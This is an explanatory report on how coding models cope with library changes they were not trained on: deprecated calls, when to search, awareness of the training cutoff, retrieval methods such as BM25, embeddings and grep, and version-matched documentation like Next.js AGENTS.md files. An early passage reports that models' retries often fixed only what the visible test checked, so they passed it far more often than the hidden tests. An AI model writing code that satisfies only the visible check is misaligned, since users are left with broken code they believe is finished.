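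Each problem has one visible test and a larger set of hidden tests, which decide the score. When a model's first attempt failed, it saw the error from the visible test and tried again. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 63.4%. With retrieved documentation instead, it reached 58.5%. Other models gained more from seeing the error. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, rose from 44.2% to 68.0%.

The second attempts often fixed only what the visible test checked. On its first attempts, GPT-4.1 passed the visible test on 49.1% of problems, almost the same as its hidden-test score. After seeing the errors, it passed the visible test on 76.8%, 13.4 points above its new hidden-test score. A programmer who has only a simple test may therefore think a corrected program is finished when it still has errors.

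The two most common errors are `TypeError` and `AssertionError`. A `TypeError` typically means that the library call itself crashed, for instance because it included a parameter that the function doesn't accept. An `AssertionError` usually means that the code ran but failed a check in the test. In one problem, GPT-4o mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. It used the parameter `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Maintainers discourage the use of a deprecated feature and often remove it later, but it usually keeps working until then. The test explicitly rejected `bw`, but in ordinary use the programmer might not have noticed a problem.

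*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma et al., 2026) counted working programs that relied on deprecated calls by scoring the same programs in two ways. It used 82 tasks for which a deprecated call still worked. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solved 25 of them (30.49%) when deprecated calls were accepted and 18 (21.95%) when they weren't, so seven of its 25 working programs relied on deprecated calls. When the model had to adapt existing code to different library versions, 18 of its 53 working programs relied on them. These shares would probably be lower in ordinary code, where many tasks have no deprecated alternative.

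The code already in a file strongly influences which call a model picks. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested seven models on 28,125 functions from public projects, each cut off just before a call that was either deprecated or the replacement for a deprecated one. The models had to write the next line. Most completions used neither call. Among those that used one of the two, 25% to 38% chose the deprecated call, depending on the model. The rate was 70% to 90% when the original function had used the deprecated call, and 9% to 18% when it had used the replacement. The best-known model tested was GPT-3.5, so the exact rates are out of date. But an agent working on an old project still reads a lot of old code. Copying its style is sensible if the project is staying on the old version, but unhelpful if the task is to upgrade it.

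Obsolete code can also give the right result but be less safe. Rust 1.77.0, released in March 2024, added a function to its stable library that returns the first few elements of a list as a fixed-size array. Liang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a cutoff of April 2024, a task that called for this function. The model wrote an older solution that checked the length by hand and used "unsafe" code, for which the Rust compiler relaxes some of its memory-safety checks. This solution would have passed a test that checked only its output. When the researchers told the model about the new function, the model used it.

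Changes should be hardest to notice when a function keeps its name and parameters but behaves differently, because a model that has never seen the change gets no clue from the name, and its code could run without an error. The evidence on whether these changes are the hardest to handle is mixed. In RustEvo², ten models averaged 38.0% on them, against 65.8% on functions newly added to the stable library, even with information about the relevant function in the prompt. In GitChameleon 2.0, changes in behaviour were the easiest kind, with 55% to 65% solved on the first attempt, and new features were the hardest, at 25% to 50%. One likely reason for the difference is that the Rust prompts supplied information about the new functions, while the models writing Python had to recall them from training. GitChameleon 2.0 also contains few changes in behaviour, all from 2023 or earlier.

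## How a model decides to look something up

A model can skip a necessary search without leaving any sign of it. When a user asks about a library missing from the model's training data, the unfamiliar name is a clue that the model should search. A request about `tidelog` gives no such clue to a model trained before version 3.0, because the model already has a name for the function, `load_gauge`. It would learn that it needed to search only by reading the new documentation page.

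### When a search is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the answer from memory is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of searching. A search is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c.$$

Suppose that any given call to a library has a 2% chance of breaking each month, and that the model's training data ended ten months ago. The chance that the call has broken is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. If a broken call wastes ten minutes of the programmer's time and a search takes 20 seconds, skipping the search loses 110 seconds on average, more than five times as long as the search takes. Now suppose the model behaves as if only one month had passed. It would then expect to lose only 12 seconds by not searching, which is less than the search takes, so it skips the search. The programmer is 90 seconds worse off on average than if it had searched.

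The break-even chance of error is $c/L$, which is 3.3% here. A model can be 96% sure of a call and still have good reason to check it, because a 4% chance of error is above that threshold.

The loss $L$ depends on how the mistake is discovered. If an agent runs its code immediately and gets a clear error message, $L$ may be no more than the effort of a second attempt. The loss can be far larger if the call runs but returns the wrong result.

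The rule assumes that a search always helps. If it corrects a wrong answer with probability $s$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$, the condition becomes

$$\big(p\,s - (1-p)\,h\big)\,L > c.$$

With $s$ = 0.9 and $h$ = 0.05, searching is still worthwhile at $p$ = 18%, where it takes 20 seconds and saves about 74. At $p$ = 2%, it would do more harm than good even if it took no time, because so few answers are wrong that searching spoils more answers than it fixes.

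A model's training and prompt shape how readily it searches. The model doesn't carry out the rule's calculation, and the rule is only a way to judge the resulting behavior.

### Whether models know their cutoff and today's date

A sensible estimate of $p$ depends on when the model's knowledge ends and how long ago that was. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the first in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, models picked a value in one question, and in a separate question picked a value and marked it as known or guessed. The researchers scored knowledge on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's.

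GPT-5's claims to know facts stopped in the third quarter of 2024, as did its measured knowledge, and both match its stated cutoff of September 2024. Within that period, its claims understated its knowledge. It answered 76% of the scored facts correctly but reported only 38% of the full set as known, and it was right on 61% of the facts it reported as unknown. Llama 3.3 70B overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept reporting facts as known until early 2023, seven quarters longer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reported 71% of the facts as known but got 36% right, where guessing would give about 27%. Pęzik and colleagues note that a single model can make both errors, stating a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from well after its training.

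Under the rule above, GPT-5 would run some needless searches because it underestimates what it knows, and Qwen would miss many necessary ones because it overestimates what it knows. But every question in this test names a month, which a model can compare with its cutoff. A request to open a file of tide measurements contains no date, and neither does the name `load_gauge`, so even a model that knows its exact cutoff could fail to check.

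Today's date is easier to supply, since a developer can write it in the prompt, but it is less clear whether the model then uses it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding out what year a model treats as the present. One is to ask the model, and the other is to have it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and check whether the next verb is in the past tense. The first year for which present and future forms become more likely than past ones is the year the model implicitly treats as current. Across 13 models without assistant training, that year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

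Putting a different year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases and the implicit year in 1.7%. A model can therefore report the date correctly and still write as though its training data had just ended. The models tested were open and far smaller than today's commercial ones, and choosing a verb tense is very different from choosing a function. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a date in the prompt will by itself make a model treat old code as possibly outdated.

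### When models search in practice

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when five commercial models used the search tools their makers provide. Half of the 400 questions were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training, and half were general knowledge on similar themes. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it answered 38 of 39 correctly when it searched. On 90 of the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information", even though a search would probably have supplied the answer. Recognizing that information is missing and deciding to search for it therefore seem to be separate abilities.

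The models also searched more often when the question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". Without one, GPT-5 mini's search rate fell from 98% to 82%, Grok's from 99% to 77%, and Mistral's from 34% to 2%.

The audit is small and has some faults, which the researchers acknowledge. They asked each question once per model and setting, and GPT-5 mini never received the instruction that told the other models to search only for current or obscure facts. They also discarded the search data for Gemini 2.5 Flash because their software recorded a search every time. The 1% figure may be the most relevant to programming. A question about a renamed function resembles a general knowledge question, because the model already has a familiar answer, and these models hardly ever search for general knowledge.

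Evidence that newer models search more readily is mixed. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were the most prone to searches that could not improve the answer. The problem was worse when results were noisy and in long conversations, where one search led to others. Searching raised accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining questions that had no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, never used its search tool in the LibEvoBench trials. The difference probably comes from the task, since models are more likely to search when given a research question than when filling a gap in a line of code, where they tend to just write the next few words.

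In coding work, more capable models seem to make more use of the material they are given. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, gave eight models an established library and a short prompt that asked them only to use it and write little code. The more capable models made better use of the library. But in 24% of trials with the short prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened it. When Luna did look, it searched the files for function names it already expected to find, so functions it didn't remember went unused. With a fuller prompt that told it to read the documentation, raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of library files it read from 2 to 15 and the share of tests it passed from 51.4% to 84.5%. The agents had no internet access, so these figures cover only reading local files, which is about the easiest kind of lookup.

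In one study, coding agents seldom responded to an error by first reading the project's documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real sessions with coding agents and found 2,034 failures, such as a failed test or a tool error. Agents turned first to documentation after 109 of them (5.4%). More often they read code (631 times) or tried the same thing again (404). Failures prompted 7.5% of the 3,033 times that agents read or wrote documentation, and API references made up 1.3% of that total. The study covers files inside the project but not web pages, so agents surely looked things up more often than these figures show.

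### Searching only when the model is unsure

If models are poor at deciding when to search, the software around them can decide instead. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried this with models from 2024 in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python programs that stop just before a call to one of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The researchers called a function rare if it appeared at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and common if it appeared more than 100 times. A call counted as valid if the function accepted its parameters.

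The model first drafted a call without help. The software used that draft as a search query, put the documentation it found into the prompt, and had the model try again. The researchers tested the effect of imperfect search by setting the retriever to return the right page only half the time.

In the selective version, the software fetched documentation only if the drafted function name was missing from an index of real functions or if the model was unsure of the name. The model counted as unsure if it gave any token in the name a probability below 0.8. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The last column also includes functions of medium frequency.

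| When the software fetched documentation | Lookups, common / rare | Valid calls, common | Valid calls, rare | Valid calls, all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 0% / 0% | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always | 100% / 100% | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Name missing or confidence low | 3.4% / 50.6% | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Always fetching documentation helped with calls to rare functions but seriously hurt calls to common ones. It must have spoiled at least 42% of the common calls that GPT-4o got right unaided, which is a very high value of $h$. In a separate test with the smaller StarCoder2-3B, the retriever had to find the right page more than 80% of the time before documentation stopped hurting the common calls.

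The damage would probably be smaller today, because a current agent can read several pages and reject the irrelevant ones, but it hasn't gone away. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that needed a project's source code but found a general help page, didn't recognise that the page was insufficient, and produced a patch that failed the tests.

The two triggers, low confidence and the index check, differ in how well they catch outdated knowledge. Low confidence is a good sign of trouble with functions the model barely knows, which include most of the rare functions here, but a poor one with `load_gauge`, which the model writes with high confidence. The index check catches `load_gauge` if the index lists the functions of the installed version, but it misses functions that kept their names while their parameters or behaviour changed. Used alone with StarCoder2-3B, the index check raised valid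 calls to rare functions from 11.6% to 36.0%, while always fetching reached 46.1%. The shortfall came from drafts that named a real but wrong function, or the right one with the wrong parameters.

### Vercel's test of skills and AGENTS.md

Another option is to keep a guide to the documentation permanently in the context. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published on 27 January 2026, compares this with letting the agent decide whether to look something up. The test covered features that were new in version 16 of Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites, and missing from models' training data.

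A skill is a package of instructions and documentation that an agent can open when it judges it relevant. AGENTS.md is a text file in a project's main folder, and agents that support it have its contents in their context on every turn. Vercel put an index of the Next.js documentation in AGENTS.md, compressed from about 40 kilobytes to 8. The index listed the documentation files for the installed version without their contents, and included an instruction to prefer retrieval to knowledge from training. The checks for each task were whether the program built, passed linting (an automatic check for common mistakes), and passed its tests.

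| Documentation supplied | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill, with the agent free to use it or not | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without an explicit instruction to use the skill, the agent did not open it in 56% of cases. Adding one raised use above 95%, but the wording affected the results. When told that it "MUST" invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one task, it wrote the web page correctly but missed a necessary change to a configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then open the skill, it wrote the page correctly and made the configuration change.

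Vercel's main explanation for the perfect score is that, with the index, the agent never has to decide whether to look something up. The results only partly support this. The agent opened the optional skill in 44% of cases, yet the overall score didn't change, so failure to open it can't be the only problem. Even when the agent opened the skill almost every time, it failed about a fifth of the tasks. The 21-point difference between the last two rows must therefore come mostly from something else, perhaps the order in which the agent read things or the form of the index.

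Even with an index, the agent still has to decide to open one of the files it lists. A change to Vercel's own tool, made at about the same time as the post, shows how much the outcome can depend on whether it does. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval* calls the original instruction "ineffective" and reports results for the prompt "Log every request to the console". In Next.js 16, this task requires a file named `proxy.ts`, which replaced `middleware.ts`, but the prompt mentions neither. Agents passed 0% of the time with the original instruction, 20% to 40% with "CRITICAL: MUST read docs", and 100% (six out of six runs) with "What you remember is WRONG".

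This is a single task, but it is almost identical to the `load_gauge` problem, because the name is old and familiar and nothing hints at a change. The successful instruction in effect sets $p$ to 1. That is too high, since much of Next.js hasn't changed, so the model does some unnecessary reading.

There are other reasons to treat the 100% with care. Vercel has an interest in agents writing good Next.js code, and its post doesn't give the model or the number of tasks. All the percentages in the table are consistent with a suite of 19 tasks. If there were 19, the test score with the optional skill was lower by only one task. Vercel also chose features that models didn't know, so a lookup was nearly always worthwhile. The test therefore can't show the drawbacks of a permanent index when a model already knows enough to do the task.

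Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, dated 17 March 2026, reports a later run with more models, in which 12 combinations of model and agent attempted 21 tasks. On average, they passed 64% of the tasks without AGENTS.md and 88% with it. All 12 improved, four of them to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, GPT-5.4 from 86% to 95%, and MiniMax M2.7 only from 52% to 62%. The score with AGENTS.md apparently adds newly passed tasks to those already passed without it, so it may hide any tasks that the documentation caused an agent to fail.

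Newer models in a family mostly started with higher scores, and scores have risen since. On Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, a suite for a different web framework, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 complete every task. Either fresher training data or better lookups could produce such a score, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which did.

Whether skills rank below a permanent index may also depend on the task. In a later Next.js trial on adopting a feature across a whole application, the score was 6 out of 7 with documentation and 7 out of 7 with a skill, though the Next.js developers called the results only "directional". In their current guide, from October 2026, they reserve skills for such multi-step work and rely on documentation for facts about the framework.

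### What a permanent index costs

An 8-kilobyte index for one library takes up about 2,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. That is negligible in a million-token context window, but fifty such indexes would fill a tenth of it, and the agent would carry that text through every turn whether or not it needed any of it. Always searching takes up no space until the agent runs a search, but every lookup takes time and risks bringing in a misleading page. Searching only when the model's confidence is low adds the least overhead of the three, but it is the least suited to familiar functions that have changed.

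Next.js has since reduced the permanent part to a few lines. Version 16.2, which Next.js (2026) announced on 18 March, includes the full documentation in the installed package, and new projects get a short AGENTS.md that points to it. In version 16.3, which Next.js (2026) released on 3 August, the development server adds that pointer to existing projects when it detects a coding agent. According to Next.js, the text opens with "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and includes an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing code.

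The documentation comes with the package, so it always matches the installed version, even on projects that stay on an old one. A web search can't guarantee that, and models make little use of a bare version number. But someone has to write the pointer to the documentation. The maintainers of a library like `tidelog` may never have thought about coding agents, so the programmer has to add the two lines to AGENTS.md, and can do so only after learning that the library has changed.

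## How the right page is found

Suppose an agent working on a project with `tidelog` 3.0 looks up how to open a gauge file. It can search 1,000 pages about Python libraries. One is the new documentation page for `read_gauge`, which mentions once that the maintainers renamed `load_gauge`. Another is an old tutorial that uses `load_gauge` eight times. Which page ranks first depends on the search method and the wording of the query.

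### Matching words

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still in wide use, scores each page by the query words it contains:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)},\qquad \text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs on page $d$, $|d|$ is the length of the page, and $L$ is the average page length. $N$ is the number of pages, and $n_t$ is the number containing $t$. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight than common ones. The constant $k_1$, often 1.2, limits the effect of repeating a word, and $b$, often 0.75, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long pages.

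Say that `load_gauge` appears on 40 of the 1,000 pages, "example" on 300 and "renamed" on 10. Their IDF values are 3.21, 1.20 and 4.56. On a page of average length, one occurrence of a word adds exactly its IDF to the score, and eight occurrences add 1.91 times as much. If the tutorial also contains "example" once, the scores are:

| Query | New documentation page | Old tutorial |
|---|---:|---:|
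| load_gauge example | 3.21 | 7.34 |
| load_gauge renamed | 7.76 | 6.14 |

One rare word is enough to reverse the order, but only someone who already suspects a change would type "renamed". Page length also affects the score. If the maintainers had recorded the change only in a changelog ten times the average length, that changelog would score 1.66 on the second query, far below the tutorial. One remedy is to split long documents into chunks and score each chunk separately.

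BM25 does not match synonyms. A page about reading gauge records scores zero for the query "open tide measurements" because the two have no words in common. BM25 works well for exact identifiers, as long as the software treats `load_gauge` as a single word. Some software splits names at the underscore, and then every page about gauges matches half of the name. BM25 also treats a version number as just another word, so a page about version 3.1 scores no higher for the query "3.0" than a page about version 1.

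### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search software computes embeddings for all the chunks in advance. When a query arrives, it computes one more and looks for the closest matches, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

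The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the query "open tide measurements" is (3, 2, 0), the new page is (2, 2, 0), the old tutorial is (4, 2, 0) and a page about payroll software is (0, 1, 3). Their similarities to the query are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.18. The search finds both gauge pages even though they share no words with the query, which BM25 couldn't do. But it ranks the tutorial slightly higher, because both gauge pages cover the same topic and differ mainly in one name and a version number, and such small differences often barely change an embedding.

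The wording of a query can favour either BM25 or embeddings. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the data library pandas, where the task was to find the source file a programmer had changed. When the query described the fault clearly and named `DataFrame.reset_index`, BM25 ranked the file first and embeddings ranked it seventh. When the query was the programmer's title for the change, which included the words "DOC" and "docs", embeddings ranked the file first and BM25 ranked it eighth, because those words matched documentation files.

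### Combining and reordering results

Since the two methods fail on different queries, a search system can run both and merge the lists. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to do so, ignores the scores and uses only each page's position $r_i$ in each list:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}$$

The constant 60 is conventional. The pandas file gets 0.0313 with the clear description (1/61 + 1/67) and 0.0311 with the original title (1/68 + 1/61), so the wording now makes little difference. A file that came first in one list and hundredth in the other would get only 0.0226.

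Xue and colleagues tested this on 539 queries from 91 projects that they had set aside until the end of their study. They scored each method from 0 to 100 using nDCG@10, which is higher when the correct files are closer to the top of the first ten results. BM25 scored 43.2, embeddings 53.3 and the merged list 55.1. They also built about 30 programs to predict which method would suit a given query, but the best did not clearly beat always merging the lists.

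Another option is reranking, in which an additional model reads the query together with the top candidates and reorders them. If the query mentions version 3.0, a reranker could detect that the tutorial was written for version 2. It can't add a page that the first search missed, and it is too slow to run on a whole collection. The evidence for it in code search is mixed. On 604 other queries, Xue and colleagues scored 57.4 with a reranker and 60.9 by merging. In *CODERAG-BENCH*, Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) reranked the top 100 results of an embedding search. This raised the share of real software faults that GPT-4o fixed from 21.0% to 21.7%, but lowered the share of short Python exercises that GPT-3.5 solved from 73.8% to 64.0%.

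### Searching in several steps

A coding agent can also search the files directly, without ranking or an index. The program grep prints every line that matches a pattern, ripgrep does the same faster, and glob lists files whose names match a pattern. With `tidelog` 3.0 installed, a search might go like this:

1. The agent searches the installed package for `load_gauge`. The only match is a line in the changelog, which gives the new name.
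2. It searches for `def read_gauge` and finds the definition in `tidelog/io.py`.
3. It reads the lines around the definition, which list the parameters.
4. It searches the project for other calls to `load_gauge` that will also need changing.

The model uses each result to choose the next search pattern. Even an empty result is useful, because a package that doesn't contain the name `load_gauge` probably doesn't have that function. Grep can't match synonyms, so a search for `open_gauge` won't find `load_gauge`, but the model can try "open", "load" and "read" in turn.

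In the same way, a model can add likely names to a query before a BM25 search. When Xue and colleagues had a language model do this, BM25's scores rose by 11 to 19 points on their four main sets of Python queries, while embeddings gained only 3 to 7 points from the same text. Adding names could backfire for a renamed function, because a model with outdated knowledge would probably add the old name, `load_gauge`. The method still worked on changes that programmers proposed after the model's release, but most names in those projects may have been older than the model.

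The main difficulty with direct search is the volume of output, since a search for `gauge` could return thousands of lines. In *Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote about ten ripgrep commands for each gap in a piece of code. Common words such as `init` brought in irrelevant matches, and the excerpts often overlapped or broke off in the middle of a function. The researchers then gave distinctive names more weight and joined overlapping excerpts. On one benchmark, this produced 7% to 16% more exactly correct completions than the best earlier method.

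Ripgrep was also much faster. In a Java project of 754,000 lines, it took 1.45 seconds, while BM25 and a method based on a graph of the code each took more than 50 seconds. The BM25 time must be due to the particular software used, because CodeRAG-Bench measured BM25 at 0.02 milliseconds per search with a ready-made index of 100,000 functions.

Agents handle long output mostly by discarding some of it. One version of the agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts every result off at 20,000 characters. Once the accumulated results pass 240,000 characters, it replaces all but the latest 12 turns with short placeholders. This leaves room for more searching, but the line about `read_gauge` may be cut before the agent sees it.

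### Searching library documentation

DocPrompting, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, retrieves pieces of library documentation that match a request and adds them to the prompt. In *EVOR*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested it on versions of SciPy and TensorFlow that they had altered, so no model could have seen the changes in training. ChatGPT solved 17.6% of the SciPy problems without documentation and 32.4% with DocPrompting. On TensorFlow, its score rose from 11.1% to 33.3%.

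EVOR, the researchers' own system, works more like a present-day agent. It drafts a program, runs it, and has a language model write a new query based on the result. It also stores each program, with any error message, as an example for later searches. The cycle ends when the program runs, when the same error occurs three times in a row, or after 30 rounds. EVOR reached 37.9% on SciPy and 53.3% on TensorFlow.

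Rewriting the query explains only a small part of this improvement. Compared with a single search of the same kinds of material, rewriting raised the SciPy score from 32.6% to 32.9% and the TensorFlow score from 40.0% to 44.4%, or two more problems out of 45. Most of the gain came when the system also added its own programs to the collection.

CodeRAG-Bench, also from 2024, compared ten search methods on several kinds of programming task. Finding library documentation was the hardest. On the two sets of problems that required searching a collection of 34,003 library documents, BM25 scored 5.2 and 6.7 (nDCG@10), and the best embeddings scored 33.1 and 37.1. When the task was to find a function within a project, every method scored above 77.

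Giving GPT-4o the correct documentation didn't help on these two sets. Its scores fell slightly, from 52.7% to 51.2% and from 44.6% to 44.2%, probably because it already knew the popular libraries that most of the problems used. On a subset with the 20 least-used libraries, its score rose from 20.7% to 27.6%. However, all the percentages for this subset would fit a total of just 29 problems, in which case the gain would be two problems.

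In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for less common libraries. They selected 1,017 APIs from four Python libraries: Polars, GeoPandas and Ibis, which handle data, and Ivy, which provides a common interface to machine-learning libraries. For each API, they took the example code from its documentation page, removed the line that called the function, and asked four models to restore it. The prompt included the expected output. The models saw either no documentation, the five pages that BM25 ranked highest, or only the correct page.

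With the five pages, the average success rate rose by between 83% and 220%, depending on the library. On Polars, for example, it went from 18.5% to 59.1%. Documentation also helped with pandas, which is far more popular, but the gain was smaller, from 56.3% to 80.0%. Some of the remaining failures came from confusion between similar functions. In one case, the task called for `starts_with`, but Qwen2.5-Coder 32B used `ends_with` when it was given the pages for both. It used the right function when it was given only the correct page.

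The researchers then deleted parts of the pages to see which mattered. Removing the example code lowered success the most. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, success with retrieved pages fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. Much of this loss came from the search, because without the examples no method placed the correct page in the top five for more than 33% of tasks. Removing the written description had little effect, and removing the list of parameters slightly improved results.

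This overstates the value of examples, because the page contained the line the model had to restore. Chen and colleagues checked this on 133 Ivy functions that had more than one example, leaving a different example on the page. Documentation still helped a lot, but deleting the example now raised the scores of all four models, from 66.2% to 78.2% for the smallest. The models had often copied a usage that didn't fit the task. A page with several varied examples should be safer than a page with one, although the study didn't test that directly.

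The choice of task also helps explain why BM25 was the best method in this study but the worst in CodeRAG-Bench. The queries here contained code copied from the documentation, while those in CodeRAG-Bench were mostly plain-language descriptions. On the 133 functions with a different example, BM25 only roughly matched the better of the two embedding models. A request to "open a file of tide measurements" is more like the CodeRAG-Bench queries, while an error message containing `load_gauge` is closer to the kind of query that suits BM25.

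### Text search and embeddings in current agents

Today's coding agents mostly use text search. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of the July 2026 releases of eleven agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. It found no use of embeddings to retrieve code in about four million lines. The agents search with ripgrep and glob, and with tree-sitter, which parses code into functions and classes. The study compared designs but didn't measure performance, so it can't show whether embeddings would help. Some popular tools do use embeddings, including the code editor Cursor, which the study didn't cover.

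Experiments that compare embeddings with text search disagree. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), agents answered 720 questions about 15 Python projects. They got 65.2% right with embeddings and 46.2% with text search, which cost more than twice as much per correct answer. But the text-search agent delegated the search to a second agent, which returned a summary, and 41.8% of its failures occurred in this hand-off. The accuracy gap also varied from 6 to 50 percentage points among the four models. The study is therefore better evidence about the risks of delegating a search than about text search itself.

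Text search did better than embedding search in two studies that didn't use code. In one, Li and colleagues replaced an embedding search with terminal tools such as grep on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions about a fixed collection of documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 80.0%, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embeddings on 116 questions about long conversation histories. Grep did better in all ten combinations of model and agent when the search results went straight into the context. Embeddings did better in five of the ten when the agent had to open a file to see the results. With the same grep search, GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 93.1% when it got the results directly and 55.2% when it had to open a file, so how an agent receives results can matter more than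 the search method. Conversation histories suit grep because the answer is often an exact date or phrase, and the researchers don't claim that grep is better in general.

In the most careful comparison for code, by Xue and colleagues, embeddings did only modestly better than BM25. On 472 edited descriptions of software faults, embeddings led by 12.1 points when both methods searched chunks of 1,000 characters. BM25 works better on whole source files, and using those reduced the lead to 3.4 points. On programmers' own descriptions of their changes, the lead was 6 to 12 points. When a language model supplied names, BM25 moved ahead on all four sets, though only the result on the edited descriptions was statistically clear.

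Better search results don't necessarily produce better code. Xue and colleagues also gave an agent different search tools for 96 tasks, and the share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files changed by only about four percentage points. *CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed files from three search methods in an agent's prompt before it started work. About 38% of the files that BM25 found were relevant, and with them the agent fixed slightly fewer faults and used 21% more tokens on those it fixed. Of the files found with embeddings, 45% were relevant, and they made little difference. When a model trained to search with grep, glob and file reading chose the files, 68% were relevant. These files reduced the tokens per fixed fault by 19% and raised the share of faults fixed from 25.8% to 27.0%. The irrelevant files probably distracted the agent, which could have found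 most of the relevant ones anyway.

None of these experiments tested whether a method finds the documentation for the right version. For finding the right version, the choice of document collection matters more than the ranking method.

### Which sources match the installed version

A web search covers the most material, but its results mix versions, and documentation sites often show the newest release by default. Su and colleagues left web results out of EVOR's standard set-up because they contained much irrelevant text and improved the scores only slightly. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) searches for official documentation through DuckDuckGo. It extracts import statements and short examples, then removes any that appear outdated or incompatible with the task. This should reduce mismatches, but the system can still misjudge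 a page that doesn't state its version.

An agent can also query a documentation server. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools. *DADL* (2026) explains that the agent's software first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted parameters, and the software can then call the tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Cursor and Visual Studio Code among the editors that support MCP servers.

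MCP standardises the exchange, but the server determines what content is returned. A server for `tidelog` could have a tool that takes a function name and a version number, or one that always returns the newest page. For the page to match the installed version, the server must hold that version's documentation, and the agent must find out which version is installed and ask for it. The server's developer also decides how to shorten or divide long results.

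Of the three, only documentation shipped inside the installed package, as with Next.js, is guaranteed to match the installed version. Next.js' *[AI] Ship bundled docs in next and generate AGENTS.md in create-next-app* added a build step that copies the documentation folder from the source code into the package, so the documentation and the code come from the same state of the project. The agent can search the documentation with grep or open a file directly by name, as with Vercel's index.

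The bundled copy leaves out the separate pages that Next.js publishes for each error message, which are only online. Versions up to 16.1 include no documentation, but a command downloads a matching copy into the project. Next.js also has an MCP server that reports compilation errors and other information from the running application. An agent can use it to check whether a call from the documentation compiles in that project.

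Most libraries don't ship a full manual, but in languages such as Python the installed package usually includes readable source code. The command `help(tidelog.read_gauge)` prints the function's parameters and any description the maintainers wrote beside the code. An agent must run it in the project's own environment, because a computer can have `tidelog` 2 installed for one project and 3.0 for another. The source code and help text also cover only the installed package. If a library sends requests to an online service, the company that runs the service can change it without anyone updating the package.

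## Fetching algorithms and methods while programming

Methods are harder to look up than functions, because the description of a problem rarely names the algorithm that solves it. An agent that looks up `read_gauge` knows it wants to open a gauge file, and the documentation describes that task in similar words. But suppose a harbour engineer has ten years of water levels, one per minute, and asks for the longest period in which the level varied by no more than 10 centimetres. A search for those words will mostly bring up pages about tides. The useful pages describe the "sliding window", a technique that programmers also apply to network traffic and share prices, and most of them don't mention water.

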